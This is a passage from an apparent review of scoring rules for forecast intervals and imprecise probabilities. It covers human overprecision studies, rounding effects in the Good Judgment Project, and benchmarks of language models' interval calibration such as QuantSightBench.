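The coverage that the grader asks for determines the penalty for width relative to error, whereas Levi's q has to be chosen separately. But a grader who has only the phrase "2028 to 2032" must guess the intended coverage. Lower scores are better, so "2028 to 2032" beats "2028 to 2031" if both are treated as 80% intervals (6.4 against 6.8) but loses if both are treated as 50% intervals (4.96 against 4.52).

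The penalty is in the units of the question, so a question about millions of dollars can outweigh one about years in the grader's average. A forecaster who can choose her questions could keep her average low by choosing those with small numbers. Greenberg describes a version for positive quantities only that uses the logarithms of the endpoints and the outcome, so changing from inches to miles has no effect. Some tests of language models also score intervals on a log scale.

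Becker and colleagues use the ordinary interval score to judge forecasts of growth and inflation in the G7 economies. They build intervals by taking the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts and adding margins based on the size of its past errors. These intervals score about as well as those of more complex statistical models, or better.

A grader can apply other proper scores to intervals by first turning each interval into a distribution, but the ranking may change. In *Measuring the performance of sensors that report uncertainty*, Martin, Molteno and Parry (2014) compared 14 methods of estimating a cow's weight as it walked over a scale, using data on 47 cows that they also weighed standing still. One method came fourth when they treated its intervals as flat distributions and used the continuous ranked probability score, but seventh under the interval score. Another method came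 first under all three rules they tested.

### Why graders can't ask for the shortest interval

A reader might prefer the shortest interval that has at least an 80% chance of being right. For the forecaster in the example, that is "2028 to 2031", which has an 82% chance, but the interval score gives her a reason to report a longer one. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show that no score can make the shortest such interval every forecaster's best report, unless the grader limits the kinds of beliefs that forecasters may have.

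A version of an example they take from Frongillo and Kash shows the difficulty. Suppose the grader asks for the shortest interval with at least 80% probability, and consider two sets of beliefs:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 to 2031 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 0 | 20% |
| Bill | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Ann's correct answer is "2027" and Bill's is "2027 to 2028". A suitable score must give Ann a strictly better expected result for "2027" than for "2027 to 2028". Suppose her view moves slightly towards Bill's, so that she gives 79.96% to 2027 and 0.04% to 2028. Her expected scores barely change, so "2027" must still have the better one. But 2027 no longer reaches 80%, so her correct answer is now "2027 to 2028". Therefore no score can give the correct answer the better expected result both before and after the change.

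Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to broader classes of beliefs, including any class that contains all single-peaked distributions over whole numbers with a given peak. They leave open whether a suitable score exists if every possible value must have positive probability density, as under a bell curve.

They also explain why the interval score is the usual choice for equal-tailed intervals. Many other scores would give forecasters the same incentive. But the interval score is the only one that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the endpoints and the outcome all shift by the same amount, apart from modified versions of it that make no difference to incentives.

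The plain hit rate rewards vagueness when forecasters choose their own width, but it gives the right incentive when the grader fixes the width and asks for the most probable interval of that width. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only score that does so. Asked for a three-year range, the forecaster should answer "2028 to 2030", which has a 70% chance of being right. The drawback is that her answer no longer shows how uncertain she is, since someone who knows nothing must also name three years.

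Coverage checks work poorly on questions with only a few possible answers. The forecaster's best 80% interval, "2028 to 2032", has an 88% chance of being right, because she can't include part of a year. She will eventually fail a check for exactly 80% coverage, even if her beliefs are perfect. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" have coverage of 80% and 100%, yet both have an expected penalty of 3 under the 80% interval score.

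### Several intervals at once

One interval reveals two points of a forecaster's distribution. Graders can learn more by asking for several intervals and a median, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did when it collected predictions about the epidemic. The weighted interval score combines them. In its usual form, with K intervals, a median m and an outcome x, it is

[½|x − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level αₖ)] ÷ (K + ½).

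The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the interval score. Each year by which an interval misses the outcome then adds the same penalty at every level, while each year of width adds a smaller penalty for a 95% interval than for a 50% one.

In the ten-year example, the forecaster's median is 2029, her equal-tailed 50% interval is "2029 to 2031" and her 80% interval is "2028 to 2032". The expected interval scores are 4.48 and 6.4, and her median misses by 1.34 years on average. Her expected weighted interval score is (0.67 + 1.12 + 0.64) ÷ 2.5, or 0.97, which equals her expected ranked probability score to two decimal places. With only two intervals, this agreement is partly luck, but the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score as the grader adds evenly spaced levels.

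Equal tails can give readers an interval that is less likely to be right than another of the same width. Her 50% interval, "2029 to 2031", has a 62% chance of being right, while "2028 to 2030" has a 70% chance. But the second range leaves a 26% chance of a later arrival, above the 25% allowed in each tail, so shifting it a year later improves the expected score.

### Scores for training forecasters

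Greenberg wanted a rule for an online program that teaches people to make calibrated predictions, and found the interval score confusing for learners. It can deduct unlimited points for one bad answer, and it heavily penalizes people who give an enormous interval to admit ignorance. It also gives the same score whether the outcome falls at the very edge of the interval or in the middle.

His "Distance" rule gives up properness to fix these problems. A forecaster can win at most 10 points and lose at most about 57. Before a small adjustment that widens every interval slightly, an outcome inside the interval earns

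10 × (1 − (d/h)²) ÷ (1 + w/c),

where d is its distance from the centre, h is half the interval's width w, and c is a scale that he set to 100. An outcome at the edge earns nothing, and a very wide interval earns almost nothing wherever the outcome falls. For quantities that could span several orders of magnitude, a companion rule uses ratios instead of distances.

With c = 100, however, the Distance rule penalizes width very little on questions about dates. After the adjustment, the forecaster in the ten-year example can expect about 6.0 points for "2028 to 2032" and 8.0 for "2020 to 2040". The second range includes many years in which she knows the milestone can't arrive, but they help keep the outcome near the middle of the range. This may do little harm in a game whose players never look for the best strategy, but it would matter in a contest. It could also teach attentive learners to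 give intervals that are far too wide. A smaller scale for dates would reduce the problem.

### Sets of categories

Categories often have no meaningful distance between them. If a forecaster says that either company A or company B will release a product first, but company C does, there may be no sense in which she was close. Researchers face the same problem with classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, when a classifier answers with a set such as "flu or a cold".

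The simplest rule for sets is discounted accuracy. A correct set of k answers scores 1/k, and a wrong one scores 0. If the set has probability p, its expected score is p/k, which is the average probability of the answers in it. That average can't exceed the highest probability among them, so naming the single most likely answer has at least as high an expected score as naming a set. For example, if a program assigns probability 0.5 each to flu and a cold, its expected score is 0.5 whether it answers "flu or a cold" or picks one at random.

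In *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) address this by taking account of risk. The program that names both illnesses earns 0.5 every time, while the one that tosses a coin earns 1 or 0. A user who dislikes that variability should prefer the set. Their metric therefore combines an objective part with one that depends on the user's aversion to risk. Two common versions give a correct set of k answers 1.6/k − 0.6/k² or 2.2/k − 1.2/k², so that a correct pair earns 0.65 or 0.80 instead of 0.50. If the years in the example are treated as mere categories, the expected scores are:

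| Report | Discounted accuracy | Correct pair earns 0.65 | Correct pair earns 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "2029 to 2030" | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 0.23 | 0.327 | 0.42 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Under discounted accuracy, someone who gives every year a 10% chance expects 0.10 from any set, so guessing a single year scores as well on average as giving the full range. Either risk-averse version improves on this by making the full range the best answer, but it does so by giving credit to an answer that rules nothing out. On yes-or-no questions, a program that always answers "yes or no" earns 0.80 under the more generous version and outranks one that picks one answer and is right 79% of the time.

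Whether that ranking is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A doctor who can order another test may well prefer the program that answers "I don't know", but that answer is no use to someone who must act at once. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025), which covers single answers, sets and probability distributions, lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision. As with Levi's q, no general theory supplies the right setting.

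### Forecasts that give a range of probabilities

Sometimes a forecaster is unsure of the probability itself and says the chance of rain tomorrow is "between 20% and 30%". Researchers call this an imprecise probability. It differs from an interval for a quantity because nobody observes the true chance of rain, only whether it rained.

One possible check adds up the lower and upper figures over many forecasts and compares the two totals with the number of events that occurred. If a forecaster gives a "20% to 30%" chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on between 20 and 30 of them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines calibration for imprecise forecasts this way and notes that "0% to 100%" always passes.

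In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) looked for a proper score for forecasts given as probability ranges. Suppose the grader applies the Brier score to whichever end of the range gives the lower penalty, using the upper figure if it rains and the lower one if it doesn't. Then "0% to 100%" always gets a penalty of zero. If the grader adds the width of the range to the penalty, "25% to 75%" gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whether or not it rains, while "50%" gets only 1/4. A forecaster whose honest view is "25% to 75%" will therefore always get a lower penalty by claiming a precision she doesn't have.

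They prove that no continuous score expressed as a single number can avoid such problems. A simplified argument with the Brier score shows why. Every single probability x has a pair of penalties, (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. A range must also have a pair. There are two possibilities:

- Some single probability does at least as well as the range in both kinds of weather. A forecaster who honestly holds the range then has no reason to report it.
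- No single probability does. Choose the x whose penalty in dry weather equals the range's. The range must then do better than x if it rains, so someone who honestly believes x has no reason to say so.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a scoring rule proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's range. They show that only a rule that gives all reports the same score meets this condition.

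Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their own theorem by using two scores, one for each end of the range. They assume that the forecaster judges a report by its worst expected score over all the probabilities she considers possible, so each score gives her a reason to report one end honestly. But the grader can't add the two scores, because someone who believes "0% to 100%" would then get a penalty of 2 for saying so and only 1.5 for saying "50%". He has to give one score priority and use the other only to break ties, which makes it hard to produce an ordinary average or league table.

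More recently, *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) scores a forecast by the loss suffered by a reader who acts on it. The reader is assumed to be cautious and to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4. Given "20% to 30%", the reader's worst-case expected loss without an umbrella is 1.2, so he carries it. He would also carry it given "30%" or "0% to 100%", so all three forecasts get the same score. The forecaster is therefore not penalized for the uninformative "0% to 100%" when the reader would have taken the precaution anyway. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, so a grader who wants both a good score and calibration has to check them separately.

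In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the reader tells the forecaster how he will choose an action when the best action differs across the probabilities in her range. He might average the expected results. If he announces a fixed average, she only has to get that average right and can misreport the ends of her range. Instead, he announces a lottery over all possible weightings of the two ends and draws one after she has reported. Since any weighting could be drawn, both ends matter, and reporting her true range becomes her only best strategy. The proof assumes that she weighs her own uncertainty in the same way as the reader. A forecaster who privately settles on 25% would still do best to report "25%" and leave out the range.

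In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) use ordinary proper scores and show that the single probabilities a forecaster would be willing to report depend on how she makes decisions. If she accepts any report that is best under at least one probability she considers possible, her acceptable reports are exactly her set of probabilities. If she judges each report only by its worst case, she gives a single number. For a range of 40% to 70%, that number is 50% under the Brier score and about 58% under another strictly proper score in the paper. The method can identify a range, but it does not score the range itself.

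In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Konek (2023) instead averages two kinds of error, which are roughly endorsing false judgements and failing to endorse true ones. This again requires deciding how much each error matters. The simplest course for a platform is to ask for a single probability and let forecasters describe their doubts in a comment. This loses some information, but none of these proposals offers a score for ranges that is as easy to use as the Brier score and makes honest reporting the best strategy without further assumptions about the forecaster.

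| Rule | Report it makes best | How a forecaster can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage target alone | Any mixture that hits the target | Give infinite intervals and a few absurd ones |
| Coverage-width criterion | A single point | Use zero width to cancel the penalty for misses |
| Fixed price for width | Only values likely enough to justify the price | Give an empty answer when very uncertain |
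| Coverage, then average width | Wide intervals on easy questions, narrow ones on hard questions | Sacrifice coverage on the hard questions |
| Interval score | Equal-tailed interval | Choose easy questions or ones with small units |
| Hit rate at a fixed width | Most probable interval of that width | Hide ignorance behind the required width |
| Greenberg's Distance rule, for dates | An interval much wider than her beliefs justify | Add impossible years on both sides |
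| Discounted accuracy | Single most likely answer | Guess instead of admitting ignorance |
| Risk-averse set scores | A few likely answers | Answer "yes or no" to hard questions |
| Brier score on the kinder end of a range | "0% to 100%" | Give that answer every time |

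## Experiments and tournament data on human forecasters

Every rule for scoring intervals needs a penalty for width, and so far the grader has had to choose how large it is. Psychologists have tried to measure how heavily readers themselves penalize width, by showing them competing estimates alongside the right answer and asking which estimate was better.

### A narrow miss against a wide hit

*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an early version of the task, in which participants imagined being a senator with two aides. One aide estimated federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and the other at $18–20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion, and participants had to say which aide they would consult in future.

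*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Knowing that the answer was 159, respondents compared the estimates "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the answer. The midpoints, 145 and 175, are almost equally far from 159, so their accuracy can't explain much of the preference.

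Their model gives each estimate a penalty:

|t − m| ÷ g + α ln g,

where t is the truth, m the midpoint of the interval, g its width and α the weight on width. The first term divides the error by the precision the estimate claimed, so missing by 10 is worse for an interval of width 2 than for one of width 20. The second term charges for width, but each extra unit costs less than the one before. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the fitted α as 0.74. With that value, "140 to 150" gets a penalty of 3.1 and "50 to 300" gets 4.1, which matches what most people chose.

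In the ten-year example, counting a single year as a width of 1, the penalties are:

| Report | Width (years) | Penalty if the milestone arrives in 2031 | Expected penalty beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 1 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 3 | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 4 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 5 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 10 | 1.75 | 1.93 |

Before the outcome is known, "2028 to 2030" is the best of the five ranges. If the milestone arrives in 2031, that range is false, but it scores only slightly worse than the two narrow ranges that contain that year and clearly better than the full range.

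For a given midpoint, the penalty is lowest when the interval's width equals the expected error divided by α. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve and α is 0.74, the interval that would best please readers like these has only a 41% chance of containing the truth.

However, the formula would make a poor official score. Dorst and Mandelkern object that it can reward an interval the forecaster knows to be wrong. Suppose she is sure that the milestone will arrive in either 2028 or 2032, with even odds. "2029 to 2031" can't be true, but its expected penalty is 1.48, and no other answer has a lower one. The expected penalty for "2028 to 2032" is 1.59.

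Later work suggests that people care more about being right than the formula implies. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 economics students what they would pay for forecasts of a share price, given the actual price. The reference forecast was a range of $48 to $52, priced at $30. Fitting the 1995 formula to the answers gave an α of 1.46, about twice the original, but the formula explained only 21% of the variation. A second model included a separate term for whether the range contained the actual price. It estimated that students would pay about $4 more if it did, and 67 cents less for each interval width between the midpoint and the actual price. The sample was small, and larger misses did not always reduce what students would pay, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

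In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) found a similar attachment to being right across 16 studies of single-value predictions. Participants tended to predict the most likely outcome. They also tended to react less to each further unit of error, so going from a perfect prediction to an error of one bothered them more than going from one to two. People with these preferences may tolerate a narrow miss, but they won't distinguish much between a large error and a very large one.

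### How often people's own intervals are right

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied people who make estimates rather than people who read them. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The first group, students at the University of Chicago, chose among scales marked in units such as centuries, decades and single years, and answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second group gave intervals they were 95% confident contained the true answer. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

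| Method | Coverage | Typical error ÷ width |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scale | 55% | 0.70 |
| 95% interval | 43% | 1.08 |
| Plus or minus | 45% | 0.71 |

The second group's intervals should have contained the true answer 95% of the time. Nobody in the group was calibrated, and the median respondent would have had to make every interval 17 times as wide to reach that rate. An estimate of "200 to 260 million" for the US population would become minus 280 million to 740 million. Asking for 95% confidence did not produce significantly wider intervals than the other two methods.

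Other groups have done about as badly. In a 1969 study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals, and 42% of the intervals missed the true value. Business managers answering questions about their own industries gave 90% intervals that contained the true value only 38% to 58% of the time. Researchers call this pattern overprecision.

The intervals still contained useful information. People gave wider ones when they knew less, and the correlation between width and error averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When people could choose the scale of their answer, 88% of answers had a midpoint within about two and a half widths of the truth. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest using the width of an intuitive interval to estimate the likely error, so that someone who answers in decades is probably off by about a decade.

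They attribute the narrowness to conversation, where a listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative but may have to wait a long time to find out whether it was accurate. A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is of little use to a listener, even if it proves right. The 1995 formula fits this account surprisingly well. At the width that the formula scores best, the ratio of expected error to width equals α, or 0.74, and two of the three groups had typical ratios of 0.70 and 0.71. But the match doesn't show that people chose narrow ranges in order to be informative, because overconfident people could produce the same ratios.

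### Choosing a grain

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002), directly studied how people choose the grain, or precision, of their answers. Forty students answered 40 questions both finely and coarsely, for example by giving a two-year interval and a ten-year interval for the fall of the Berlin Wall. They then went back and chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

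The students chose the fine answer 41% of the time. Their answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 32% if they had always given the fine answer and 75% if they had always given the coarse one. They also chose fairly sensibly, since the fine answer was right in 50% of the cases where they gave it and would have been right in only 21% of the others.

Two explanations for their choices resemble the philosophers' theories. People might weigh probability against informativeness for each possible answer, as in Dorst and Mandelkern's model of guessing, or they might give the most precise answer that clears a fixed level of confidence. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) reported that the threshold model accounted for about 90% of choices and the weighing model for 76%. When the experimenters paid more for precise answers, people lowered the threshold.

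A forecaster with an 80% threshold would answer "2028 to 2031" in the ten-year example. But someone who gives every year a 10% chance would have to name eight of the ten years, and Ackerman and Goldsmith doubted that people actually do this. Few people would say that *Snow White* came out "sometime between 1880 and 1970", even if they weren't confident in any narrower range. Ackerman and Goldsmith proposed that people also have a minimum standard of informativeness, below which an answer seems ridiculous.

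Respondents who could choose how precisely to answer often gave answers that fell short of their own confidence standard, particularly on questions they knew little about. Offering "don't know" as an answer let them avoid doing so. Likewise, an expert who must name a date when forecasting may name one she doesn't believe in to avoid looking foolish. A "don't know" option removes that pressure, but it also lets forecasters skip the hard questions.

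### Informative answers or overconfidence

The usual explanation for overprecision is that people are overconfident. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a taste for informative answers explains much of it, and they point to three findings that simple overconfidence doesn't predict:

- People give intervals of similar width whether the experimenter asks for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence.
- In one study, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. The average answer was six.
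- In another, people's 80% intervals were right 39% of the time when they named the whole interval, but 57% when they gave the lower and upper bounds as separate answers.

On their account, asking for an interval invites a guess, and a narrower guess rules out more. Asking for one bound doesn't have that effect, because "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million". The second finding is the most persuasive, because if people expect only 60% of their 90% intervals to be right, much of the shortfall comes from giving intervals they don't believe with 90% confidence.

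Narrowing answers to make them more informative doesn't explain all of people's overconfidence. In a second experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues fixed the width of each answer and asked 32 students for the probability that it was right. The students couldn't make an answer more informative by narrowing it, but they were still overconfident. They gave fine answers an average probability of 45%, and 28% were right. They gave coarse answers an average probability of 71%, and 65% were right. When they said they were certain of a fine answer, they were wrong 31% of the time.

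Paying people more for honest intervals could help separate the two explanations. Someone who narrows intervals to be helpful should then stop, while someone who is overconfident will keep giving narrow ones. Dorst says in reply to a reader that most of the studies offered no suitable reward. An experiment could base payment on Winkler's interval score, which rewards honest bounds.

### The conjunction fallacy

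The same dispute arises over the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller". The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

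Dorst and Mandelkern think people are offering the better guess. Suppose Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and a 9% chance of being a feminist bank teller. The longer description is almost as likely to be true and rules out more. If the question has four possible answers (bank teller or not, feminist or not), the longer description is the better guess under their formula whenever J is above about 1.5, a value that puts very little weight on informativeness. In a related experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter (1993), people often guessed that a student belonged to a narrow category, such as physics, rather than a broader one, natural sciences. They did this even when the broader answer had the higher expected payoff.

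Two other results from 1983 are harder to explain this way. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would rather bet on, 56% still chose the longer one, although a bet pays only if the statement is true. They also asked 115 people at a forecasting congress for numerical probabilities. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. By Dorst and Mandelkern's own argument, a high probability is no more informative than a low one, so a preference for informativeness shouldn't have raised the second figure. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is.

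Both mechanisms probably contribute, and they need different remedies. Asking for probabilities or separate bounds should help a forecaster who narrows her answers to be useful. A forecaster who finds a detailed scenario more believable than a bare claim needs to see her own track record, or someone else's estimate of how likely each step is.

### What rounding does to probabilities

Forecasters can also be vague about probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of succeeding. But they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

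Analysts often defend such language by saying that world politics doesn't permit anything more exact. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this defence in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

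The researchers split the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. Two categories stood for phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three stood for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for terms from "remote" to "almost certain". They used two seven-category scales, one with equal steps and the official 2015 scale, which has narrower categories at the extremes. They then worked out how much the Brier score rose on each question. The average rises were:

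| Group | Brier score before rounding | Official seven terms | Seven equal steps | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding hurt superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, more than any other group. The median increases in their error were 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because a small error on an easy question can multiply many times over and still be small.

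The ten-year example shows where such losses come from. Rounding a belief q to p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier penalty:

| Belief | Penalty if honest | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for 2029 | 0.210 | Becomes 17%, penalty rises 8% | Becomes 25%, penalty rises 1% |
| 4% for 2027 | 0.038 | Becomes 17%, penalty rises 42% | Becomes 25%, penalty rises 115% |

Coarse categories reduce accuracy most for forecasters who can tell a 4% chance from a 20% one. For most people, using the seven official terms reduces accuracy very little. However, the calculation assumes that the reader translates each term back into the right midpoint. Kennedy did not, so verbal forecasts probably lose more accuracy in practice than the calculation shows.

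These results have other limits. Friedman and colleagues rounded numerical forecasts afterwards instead of randomly assigning some people to answer in words. On average, forecasts were made only 76 days before their questions closed, so the results may not carry over to forecasts about AI that look five or ten years ahead.

### False precision

Critics of numerical forecasts worry that they look more exact than they are. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The tournament data support him in one respect. When forecasts are rounded to seven equally spaced values, those between 0 and 14% become about 7%. Across all forecasters, rounding the forecasts in the lowest and highest categories improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many of those forecasts were too extreme, and rounding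 moved them towards the middle. Rounding made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate.

The results also don't show that single percentage points matter. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, so most people were already using a scale of roughly 21 steps.

The same method can estimate how much of one person's precision is meaningful. A grader rounds the person's past forecasts to coarser and coarser steps and notes where the score starts to worsen. Friedman and colleagues call the accuracy that finer numbers add "returns to precision". They found that skill, effort and training predicted these returns better than education, numeracy or cognitive style.

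For a single forecaster, though, this test requires a very long record. Suppose a grader wants to know whether she does better by saying 63% when the true chance is 63% than by rounding to 60%. The expected difference in Brier score is only 0.0009 per question, while chance moves the difference by about 0.03 either way. The expected advantage would reach two standard errors only after around 4,000 independent questions. With 100 questions, the grader could reliably detect rounding only if it moved her forecasts by about 19 percentage points or more.

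Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider finer-grained estimates more precise and have more confidence in them. A forecaster who writes "63%" when she means "about 60%" can therefore gain unearned trust from readers while barely lowering her score.

In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and Obama wondered whether the figures disguised uncertainty. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the tournament study, suggests asking analysts for both a numerical likelihood and their confidence in it. Most people would be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while an analyst might give a foreign coup the same chance because she knows almost nothing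 about it.

Analysts often state how confident they are in a judgment instead of how likely it is to be true. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency expressed "moderate confidence".

Knowing how firm a forecast is helps someone decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence, but ordinary scoring rules don't measure firmness. A forecaster could add "low confidence" to every estimate as an excuse for later errors without affecting their score. A platform could instead ask for an interval showing how far the crowd's probability is likely to move over the next three months, and score it like any other interval.

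## Tests of language models' probabilities and intervals

Language models, like people, give intervals that are too narrow. The fullest evidence comes from QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026. They tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical questions, asking for intervals with a 90% chance of containing the answer.

### QuantSightBench

The questions come from news articles, and their answers became public between September 2025 and January 2026. All the models had finished training on text before then. They answered in three settings. They saw only the question in the first and also got some background in the second. In the third, they worked as agents and could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 any number of times before answering.

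None of the agents reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%, GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, GLM-4.7 at 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance could move each figure by about 2.5 points either way, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores but too little to explain any model's shortfall from 90%.

Coverage on real forecasts may be lower still. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer from memory or simple lookup, but two of their three printed examples look like such questions. One asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they set at $300 billion in November 2024. The other asks for the confirmed death toll of a June 2025 air crash, which news reports gave that summer. A model that finds the answer can give a very narrow interval and still be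 right.

Searching helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage as an agent (74.6%) than with background alone (76% to 78%, depending on how much it reasoned). Coverage was about 86% on questions that agents answered after one search and 65% on those they answered after five, probably because agents searched more when a question was hard.

The models also gave wider intervals when their midpoints were further from the truth, which suggests that the intervals partly reflected the models' uncertainty. But this evidence is weakened because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both width and error by the true answer before comparing them, which can create a positive relationship between the two even if they are unrelated.

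### Asking for more confidence

When the instructions didn't mention a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Three models gave intervals at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence. They widened their intervals as the target rose, but not by enough, and their coverage fell further short of the higher targets.

Smaller and older models barely adjusted their intervals to the confidence level requested. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the requested confidence was 90%, 59% when it was 95% and 64% when it was 99%. People show much the same pattern. Across models, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

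Much of this fault is easy to correct by adjusting the intervals after the model gives them. Epstein and colleagues used 500 puzzles to work out how far to widen each model's intervals, then widened its intervals on 500 others by the same margin. Coverage came close to the target, and GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99% level improved from 238 to 109 (lower is better). A user with enough past answers can correct a model's calibration this way, but widening every interval equally doesn't show which questions the model knows least about.

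Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally had better coverage on QuantSightBench, so models released since may do better. Later tests don't establish whether they do. In *FinBench* (2026), a pilot study of share prices, 80% intervals had coverage of 81% to 83%, but each model made only three to nine forecasts, too few to measure coverage reliably. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.8 but grades forecasts by quantile loss, a component of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and quantile loss doesn't separate poor calibration from lack of knowledge. An August survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), still describes language-model forecasters as often poorly calibrated.

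### The mean log interval score

Qin and Andriushchenko also use Winkler's interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses. To keep questions with large numbers from dominating the average, they take the natural logarithm of both bounds and the outcome first. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome y, the penalty is

ln(u/l) + 20 × ln(l/y) if y is below l, or ln(u/l) + 20 × ln(y/u) if y is above u.

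If the interval contains the outcome, only the first term applies. The 2025 silver shortfall was 117.6 million ounces, so the interval "100 to 200" scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the shortfall had been 400 million ounces, the same interval would have scored 0.69 + 20 × 0.69, or about 14.6.

This score and coverage can rank models differently. Opus 4.6 had lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better score (7.00 against 7.32), and GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that GPT-5.1 concentrates its intervals better, and that Sonnet 4.5, with 68.0% coverage and a poor score, gives wide intervals that still often miss the true value.

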